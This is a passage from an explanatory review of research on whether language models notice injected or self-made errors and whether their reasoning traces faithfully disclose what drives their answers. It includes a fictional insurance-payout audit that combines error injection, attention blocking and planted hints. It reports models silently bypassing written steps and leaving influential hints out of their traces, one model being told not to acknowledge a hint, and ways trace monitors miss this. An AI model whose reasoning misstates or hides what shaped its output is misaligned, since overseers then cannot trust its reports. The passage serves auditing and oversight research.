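The false alarm occurred in all eight domains for at least one timing of the swap, and in five when the swap was in place from the first token of the answer. The researchers tested the opposite change in the five domains where short prefills reliably triggered detection: food, sport, chemical elements, art forms and technology. Before the swap, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" ranged from 0.56 to 0.99. Afterwards it was 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four.

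The verdict clearly depends on comparing the answer with something stored at the question. G. and Lindsey call this stored information the model's intent, but the swap replaced the model's whole reading of the question. If the cache represents a question about haggis, an answer about pizza looks out of place whether or not the model intended anything. The result before the swap is better evidence for a more specific expectation, because haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food". But "Haggis is" is an abrupt way to begin that answer, and the model may have reacted to that.

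The researchers also split the effect of the swap into a part along the directions for surprise and entropy and a part outside them. Only the part outside those directions changed the verdict. Foreign text can therefore affect a model's certainty through one mechanism while the model's report about the text relies on another.

### Detecting a prefill and resisting it

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found a similar separation in behaviour. They took everyday choices on which a model always gave the same answer, such as indie or blockbuster games, and prefilled the model's turn with reasoning or an answer that favoured the other option. They measured whether the model returned to its usual choice, and separately asked it whether someone had inserted text into its turn.

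Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of prefills that opposed its preference, depending on where the text was inserted, and it never disowned text it had written. When the inserted text was reasoning, it moved away from the prefilled choice 48.6% of the time. In 32% to 40% of trials, it either detected the prefill and followed it anyway or resisted it without detecting it. Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Claude models much more likely to detect it but had little consistent effect on whether they resisted it. Whether the text opposed the model's preference affected resistance more than detection.

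These detection rates come from direct questions. When the researchers replaced an earlier turn and only asked the models to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement.

A model can also use superficial cues to tell correctly whether it wrote something. Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally added to another model's messages. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim programming attempts as their own when the attempts had succeeded than when they had failed. If an auditor injects an error, a model might therefore disown the step because it is wrong, even if the model has no other sign that someone else wrote it.

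### Errors the model made itself

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, studied mistakes that no experimenter had planted. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters made 15,200 attempts at maths problems. After each step, they had to state how confident they were in that step and in everything so far. Theron kept problems that a model solved only some of the time, and used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first wrong step. This produced 2,017 traces with errors.

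At the first error, the models' average confidence that everything so far was right ranged from 95.1% to 99.9%. Confidence dropped by at least 10 points at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models'. Llama's confidence also fell by that much at 4.1% of comparable correct steps, so the errors can't explain all of the 8.7%. The probability that a wrong step had lower confidence than a correct step at the same position in a trace was between 50% and 56%, where 50% is chance.

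Theron then cut traces just after an error and replaced the stated confidence with either 95% or 10%. In another version, Theron kept the model's own figures and added a sentence beginning with "Wait" that said the step contained an error. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

| | Wrong step, 95% | Wrong step, 10% | Wrong step, "Wait" | Correct step, 95% | Correct step, 10% |
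|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 37.0% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 35.2% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 13.3% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 43.0% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

The models could repair some of their errors once the text expressed doubt, but they rarely expressed that doubt themselves. They also abandoned correct reasoning when the doubt was unfounded. Inserting doubt therefore helps only if whoever inserts it is right often enough. The break-even point is

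minimum share of correct warnings = loss on correct steps / (gain on wrong steps + loss on correct steps)

For Llama, this is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%.

A stated percentage may be a poor measure of what a model computes internally. Theron didn't check whether the token probabilities reflected the errors, and didn't ask the models to judge their steps in a separate conversation. The models were also small and hadn't been trained as reasoning models, so the exact rates may not apply to today's leading systems.

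Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether the position of an error matters by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. The measure is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot, in which a model fails to correct an error in its own turn that it would correct in a user's message, averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. For example, a model corrected a user's claim that 1 + 1 = 3, but ended its turn without correcting the claim when it appeared there. The position of the error may explain this difference, since a user's message gives the model a fresh turn to reply, while an error in its own turn may come where a response would normally stop. Tsui notes that the design can't separate the effect of position from that of authorship. Adding "Wait" after the error,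 which also keeps the response going, reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

The effect was much smaller for errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these errors as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

### Where "wait" comes from

If adding "Wait" can cause a correction, a model that writes "Wait" on its own may not have found an error yet. In a keyword search for signs of reflection in DeepSeek-R1's outputs, *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that about 97.2% of them were the word "wait". Keyword-based measures of reflection may therefore mostly count this one word.

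Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of open models. They examined 18 models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, starting from pretrained models that hardly ever wrote the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 still almost never wrote it. By contrast, 13 of 14 models adopted it after fine-tuning on written reasoning traces. So models mostly learn the word from examples, and they can become much better at mathematics without it.

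A model that learned to write "wait" from examples can still use it in response to errors. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3, an open model, the beginnings of solutions with and without an injected arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it appeared after 47.1% of the beginnings with an error and 19.9% of those without. Afterwards, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%. The model had become better at distinguishing errors from correct steps, but also more likely to write "wait" in either case.

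Because most steps in a good trace are correct, the false alarms can still outnumber the true ones. Suppose 5% of steps contain an error. With the later rates, the chance that a "wait" follows an error is

0.05 × 0.737 / (0.05 × 0.737 + 0.95 × 0.254) ≈ 13%

That is more than double the 5% for a random step, but about seven in eight uses of "wait" would follow a correct step. The result for OLMo-3 may also not hold for other models. In another experiment by Kou and colleagues, reinforcement learning made a small model that had just learned the word stop using it completely, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

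Reasoning models often write "wait" without going on to correct anything. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that they mostly use reflection to confirm the answer they already have. In *Oops, Wait* (2026), a "wait" that comes before a jump in the probability of the answer tends to introduce a new line of thought, while one that comes after the jump tends to introduce a check. These uses may also have different internal causes. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) found features active just before "wait" that make the word more or less likely. Changing some of them led the model to start again, double-check or express uncertainty.

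"Wait" is therefore a learned habit that errors make more likely. Human editing terms such as "uh" and "sorry" are partly learned too, so "wait" isn't meaningless just because a model learned it from training data. The greater difference may be that a speaker who says "sorry" before a correction has normally noticed the error already, while a model can write "wait" by chance or habit and find the error only because it then checks.

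### People and models compared

The experiments with taboo words suggest that people can stop some errors before they say them. A model can do something similar while computing a single token, because later layers can override what earlier layers favoured. This doesn't always improve the output. In trials where Lederman and Mahowald's models denied an injection, middle layers had often raised the odds of "yes" to between 10 and 1,000 times their normal level before the late layers reduced them again. Once the program draws a token, the standard procedure adds it to the text without a further check, so a model can't keep an unlucky draw out of the text.

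Neither a speaker nor a model can take back an error after making it, and a model's wrong token stays in its context even if the model corrects it. But a reasoning model can use its trace as a draft and leave the mistake out of its final answer, as in the problem about Janet's eggs.

Chance affects a model's output when the program draws a token, whereas slips in people seem to arise at several stages of planning.

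To notice an error, a speaker or a model needs something to compare it with. In Levelt's theory, speakers compare what they hear themselves say with what they meant. A model does something similar when it judges a prefill, comparing the finished text with information it stored earlier. Its surprise signal is closer to the rival theory, in which speakers detect errors through conflict between words, because the signal depends only on how likely the alternatives were, not on which was right. A model can also check for errors by solving the problem again from the original text.

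### When an injected error looks foreign

A model's activations depend on the text and its format, with no separate record of who wrote each token. If an auditor writes "54" where the model might have sampled it by bad luck, and everything else is identical, the model's computation from then on is the same in both cases. Text is therefore foreign to the model only if it doesn't fit what the model would have written.

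An injected error therefore reproduces one of the model's own slips only if the model could plausibly have made that error, in that wording, at that point. Many injected errors don't meet this condition, because a second model often words them and experimenters usually put them into problems that the tested model can solve. The wording may lead the model to treat the step as text it didn't write, and the unexpected error may make it less certain and more likely to recalculate. An error that the model was likely to make has neither effect. This may help explain why, in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, a model recognised nearly all artificial Sudoku errors but few real ones.

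The bias can also go the other way. Tsui's models often failed to correct an injected error in their own turn, although they could correct the same error in the user's message. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model corrects injected errors more often, or less often, than its own. If token probabilities are available, the auditor can at least check whether the model gave the injected step about the same probability as it gives its own errors.

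## Combining the tests into an audit: a worked example

Suppose an insurer uses a language model to calculate payouts, and its staff read each reasoning trace before they approve a payout. They ask an auditor how far they can rely on the traces. The audit described here is only a proposal for combining the tests. The insurer, its model and the audit results are fictional, but results with a named source are real.

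In a typical claim, a storm causes $900 of damage. The customer pays the first $200 (the deductible), and the insurer pays 80% of the rest. The correct payout is 0.8 × ($900 − $200) = $560.

### Claims and predictions

The auditor tests two claims. The first is that the figures in the trace determine the payout, which would make the trace load-bearing. The second is that the trace mentions everything else in the file that affects the payout, which is one part of faithfulness. Before collecting data, the auditor records both claims and the model's exact version and temperature. The example uses a model with open weights because part of the audit needs access to its activations.

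Models follow wrong steps more often on harder problems, so every test must use problems of similar difficulty. The auditor runs the model ten times on each candidate problem and keeps 300 that it solves in eight or nine runs. An error's position also matters. Jia and Mu found that errors a quarter of the way through a trace propagated in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for errors three-quarters of the way through. The auditor therefore alters one step halfway through one correct trace per problem.

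To make the altered step look less foreign, the auditor takes it from a trace the model wrote for another version of the claim, one with a $300 deductible. The line "900 − 200 = 700" becomes "900 − 300 = 600". If the model follows this step, it will calculate a payment of $480.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, swapped reasoning in a similar way. Their models had to move unlocked files and leave locked ones alone, using messages that reported when a file's lock had changed but not its new state. They gave a model reasoning it had written for a history in which one lock was different. The model acted on that reasoning, even though the correct history was still in its prompt.

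If the model bypasses the altered step without saying so, it may have recalculated the payout, or it may have stored the payout while reading the claim. To tell which, the auditor plans to repeat the test while blocking the model's access to the $200 after the altered step.

| How the model gets the payout | After the altered step | With the deductible also blocked |
|---|---|---|
| It uses the written figure | It writes $480 | It still writes $480 |
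| It calculates again from the claim | It writes $560 | It writes $560 much less often |
| It stored the payout while reading | It writes $560 | It still writes $560 |

### Three hundred altered steps

The model follows the wrong figure to a wrong payout in 120 of the 300 continuations, openly corrects it in 60 and silently bypasses it in 120. When the auditor reruns the model from the unaltered steps, only 9 of the 300 payouts are wrong, so the altered figure caused nearly all the errors.

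The rate of silent bypass is 40%. A common 95% interval for a share p of n cases, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. Here it runs from about 35% to 46%. The formula assumes independent cases, which is why the auditor uses each problem only once. If 100 problems had supplied three errors each, and outcomes within a problem had a correlation of 0.5, the 300 cases would be worth only 150 independent ones. The interval would then widen to about 33% to 48%.

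The interval also doesn't account for disagreement about labels. If 30 of the open corrections counted as silent bypasses under a stricter definition of correction, the bypass rate would be 50%, outside the interval, while propagation would stay at 40%. The auditor should report the results under both definitions.

The labeler also needs testing, especially if it is another language model. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes a suitable check. The researchers made five versions of each of 720 correct solutions, one unedited and four with different kinds of error, and recorded which errors a judge detected. The unedited versions are essential for identifying a judge that objects to everything, since it would also catch every error.

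The written figures do not always determine the payout, since the model reached the right payout despite the wrong figure in 180 of 300 cases. Staff could see what had happened in the 60 open corrections. In the 120 silent bypasses, they would read figures that lead to $480 and then a payout of $560.

### A new calculation or a stored payout

Both explanations of silent bypass are plausible. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that when models gave their final answer, they directed an average of 71% of their attention to the question and 29% to the trace. Attending to the question doesn't prove that a model used it, but *CASE* reports a more direct test. When the researchers changed the question and kept the trace, an unmodified Llama 3.1 model changed its answer on 35.8% of a set of easy science questions.

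There is also evidence that models can have an answer ready early. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to read the final answer from the activations of two large reasoning models well before a monitor could infer it from the trace, especially on questions that mainly required recall.

The auditor's block works on attention, through which one token takes in information from earlier ones. The weight that token i gives to token j is

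w_ij = exp(A_ij) / Σ_k exp(A_ik)

where A_ij is a score that the model computes. Setting A_ij to minus infinity makes the weight zero. The auditor does this for every token after the altered step, wherever the $200 appears earlier. A stored payout would survive, because the claim gives the 80% after the deductible. The model couldn't have worked out the payout until it had read both, so it must have stored the result at a later token, which the block leaves visible.

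When the auditor blocks the deductible, 36 of the 120 silent bypasses still end in $560, compared with 108 when the auditor blocks an irrelevant number, such as the policy number. This suggests that the model usually went back to the deductible and recalculated. It may instead have worked out the 700 while reading the $200 and retrieved it from there, but a stored payout can't explain most of the cases.

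The other 36 cases are consistent with a stored payout but don't prove one. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, explains how information can get around such a block. Tokens between the question and the answer pick up the question's content in the early layers, and the model can then draw on those tokens when it produces the answer. A copy of the $200 could get around the block in the same way. Replacing the activations at the end of the claim wouldn't prove a stored payout either, because those activations could contain copied figures as well as a result.

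The block can also disturb the model in other ways. Attention weights must add up to 1, so removing one token increases the weight on others, possibly including the wrong 600. Blocking the policy number shows part of this effect. The auditor should also apply the block to unaltered traces. If the model then gets many of those payouts wrong, the block has damaged more than its ability to recalculate.

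Deleting the $200 from the text is a different test, because the model would then process the whole trace again without it. *CASE* compared the two approaches on a Llama model that the researchers had trained to rely on its trace. Accuracy on easy science questions was about 94% with both. But replacing the trace with dots changed 64% of answers when they had blocked the question, and only 37% when they had deleted it.

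### Comparing the model's own errors

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) explains that researchers inject errors partly because natural ones are hard to control. An injected error has a known location, and the experimenter can put the same one into many traces. The insurer's staff, however, need to know what happens after errors the model makes itself.

The auditor randomly selects 400 of the unaltered runs and checks every line, whether or not the payout is right. Eighty runs contain an error. Of these errors, 60 propagate, 4 get an open correction and 16 end in a silent bypass. The propagation rate is 75%, compared with 40% for injected errors. The problems are the same, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap.

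Rerunning the model from just before each error shows that 20 were unlucky draws and 60 were errors that the model tends to repeat.

| | Number | Propagated |
|---|---|---|
| Injected errors | 300 | 120 (40%) |
| Unlucky draws | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Errors the model tends to repeat | 60 | 52 (87%) |

In this example, the injected errors behave like unlucky draws, and the injection test makes the model look much better at recovering from errors than it is. The exact match in propagation rates is partly luck, though, because with only 20 unlucky draws, the interval for their rate runs from 22% to 61%. If the injected errors had propagated more often than the natural ones, the auditor would need to check whether the injected errors had affected more important steps.

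Looking only at runs with wrong payouts would have been misleading, because all 60 errors in those runs propagated. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that early errors typically carried through to the end of the trace. The same problem limits that finding, because all 601 traces examined had ended in a wrong answer, which excluded every successful recovery.

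### Planting a known cause

The claim that the trace mentions other influences is harder to test. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that no measure of faithfulness can serve as a gold standard when nobody knows the model's underlying reasoning. An experimenter can partly get around this by planting a hint, which provides one known cause.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews the history of this method. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that these changed models' answers but weren't mentioned in their reasoning. In 2025, in experiments that Barez and colleagues cite, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six kinds of hint. Reasoning traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace isn't evidence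 that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

Young's own experiments, published in March 2026, covered 12 open-weight models from nine families. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 runs. A language model judged the traces and found that 69.7% acknowledged the hint's influence. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

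How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79.4% of influential hints that offered an answer from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 53.9% of those citing a professor and 35.5% of those claiming that the model had given the same answer before. An audit that used only answer-key hints would therefore overestimate how often models acknowledge the other two kinds.

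The choice of judge mattered too. A second method, which combined a keyword search with a panel of three other models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one method and seventh by the other, so the results don't support Young's claim that the models' relative rankings remain stable. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 74.8% is nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

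In the insurer's audit, the planted hint is a note in the file: "A colleague has estimated the payout at $640." The auditor runs each claim several times with and without the note, because the payout can also change by chance. If the note makes a $640 payout more likely, the auditor checks whether the trace mentions the note.

### When the trace leaves out the hint

Now suppose the model pays $640 and its trace never mentions the note, but subtracts $100 instead of $200. The trace omits a cause, but the note may still have affected the payout through the wrong subtraction, since 0.8 × ($900 − $100) = $640. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests wrongly treat such incomplete traces as unfaithful.

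They measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the trace. If P(hint, trace) is the probability of the hinted answer for a given combination, then

direct effect = P(with hint, original trace) − P(without hint, original trace)

indirect effect = P(without hint, new trace) − P(without hint, original trace)

where the new trace is the one that the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose the probability of $640 is 5% with neither the note nor the new trace, 20% with only the note and 65% with only the new trace. The direct effect is then 15 percentage points and the indirect effect is 60. For hints that cited a professor, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect in all three of their smaller models, even though the traces didn't mention the hint.

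Staff might notice the $100, which is a good reason to keep reading traces. But the trace still omits why the $100 appeared, so the $100 doesn't support the claim that the trace mentions other influences.

Their other argument is weaker. They generated many traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. For one Gemma model and the professor hint, this chance approached 90% with 16 traces. They take the increase as a sign that single traces are often merely incomplete. But if each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would mention it would be 1 − 0.87^16, or about 89%. The insurer's staff read one trace per claim, so 13% is the relevant figure for them.

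Hint tests also cover only the influences that someone thought to plant. If a hint doesn't change the answer, the test can't show whether the model would disclose its influence, and a trace can mention a hint that had no effect. The judge can also mislabel traces. Zaman and Srivastava found that only 36% of the traces their judge labelled as mentioning the hint did so, and that the judge missed 69% of the traces that did mention it. Their conclusions held when they kept only traces that contained none of the hint's words.

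### How often a warning is right

The insurer would like an automatic detector to flag suspicious traces, and the auditor can use the planted notes to test one. The detector flags 140 of 200 traces that leave out an influential note (70%) and 40 of 200 traces from files without a note (20%), so 78% of its 180 flags are correct.

That percentage is so high because half the test traces had a hidden cause. Suppose only 30% of the insurer's everyday traces are unfaithful in this sense. Out of 1,000 traces, the detector flags 210 of the 300 unfaithful ones and 140 of the 700 others. The chance that a flag is right is

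0.3 × 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 60%

Two in five flags are false alarms, and 90 of the 650 unflagged traces are unfaithful. If only 10% of traces were unfaithful, just 28% of flags would be correct.

The detector's overall accuracy is 77%, only seven points above the 70% it would get by never flagging anything. Because accuracy can be inflated this way, Shen and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa and the F1 score in their benchmark of eleven detectors. These measures give less credit for choosing the more common label.

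The auditor can also work backwards from the share of traces flagged, f, to estimate the share that is unfaithful:

u = (f − 0.2) / (0.7 − 0.2)

If the detector flags 35% of traces, u is 30%. This assumes that the detector works as well on natural influences as on planted notes. Suppose instead that 30% of traces left out the influence of a customer's address, and the detector caught only 40% of those. Fewer than half of its flags would then be right.

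Some detectors measure something other than faithfulness. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, compared four leading models' answers with and without reasoning, and counted a trace as faithful if the two answers differed. A model that can solve an easy problem in its activations is therefore counted as unfaithful, even if its trace is accurate.

The score for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.27 with one attempt per problem to 0.89 with five. Mehta generated every attempt in the same way, so the number of attempts should hardly affect the average. The rise is more likely to come from a measurement error than from a change in the model's reasoning. Some results are also probably missing, because the accuracy reported for five attempts is 74.3%, and 74.3% of the test's 100 problems isn't a whole number.

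### Separating faithfulness from efficiency

A silent bypass may also mean that the altered step was never needed. If the insurer's model converts the damage into euros and then ignores the result, changing that line shouldn't affect the payout. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) propose a measure that distinguishes this kind of unnecessary step from unfaithfulness.

They use a language model to map which earlier steps each step logically needs. They then measure how strongly earlier steps affect the tested model's probabilities for each later step and for the answer. This divides the total dependence into four parts, shown here with invented amounts.

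| | Steps that lead to the answer | Steps that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on steps that the logic requires | 60 | 20 |
| Dependence on other earlier steps | 15 | 5 |

Unfaithfulness is the share in the bottom row, (15 + 5) / 100 = 20%. Inefficiency is the share in the right-hand column, (20 + 5) / 100 = 25%. A model that actually follows a pointless detour is inefficient but faithful.

To test the measure, Liu and colleagues showed a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model its own earlier answer, presented it as an expert's opinion, and told the model not to acknowledge it. Unfaithfulness at the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems, but unfaithfulness across the whole trace didn't rise. When they gave the model a secret outline of the solution instead, unfaithfulness across the whole trace rose from 17.7% to 18.9%. Asking the model to avoid redundant steps cut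 inefficiency from 35.6% to 17.7%.

These are averages, and the changes in unfaithfulness are too small to suggest that the score could pick out individual traces. Neither score was consistently related to whether answers were correct, so accuracy can't stand in for either. The measure also takes the prompt as given and covers only dependence between steps, so it doesn't directly measure an influence that runs straight from the colleague's note to the payout. The auditor still needs the planted hints for that, but the measure's map of the steps would help the auditor choose which steps to alter.

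### What each result permits

| Result | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Altered figures carry through to the payout | The written figures constrained the payout in those cases | The trace mentions every influence on the payout |
| Silent bypass becomes rarer when the model can't reread the deductible | The model usually needed to go back to the claim | The original trace was inaccurate |
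| Silent bypass continues despite the block | The model didn't need to reread the deductible directly | The model had stored the payout |
| The model recovers more often from injected errors than from its own | The injection test overstates recovery from natural errors | The model knew that someone had altered the trace |
| A planted note changes the payout and the trace leaves it out | The trace omitted a cause | The written steps had no effect |
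| The trace mentions the note whenever it changes the payout | The model disclosed this kind of note in the test | The model discloses influences that nobody planted |
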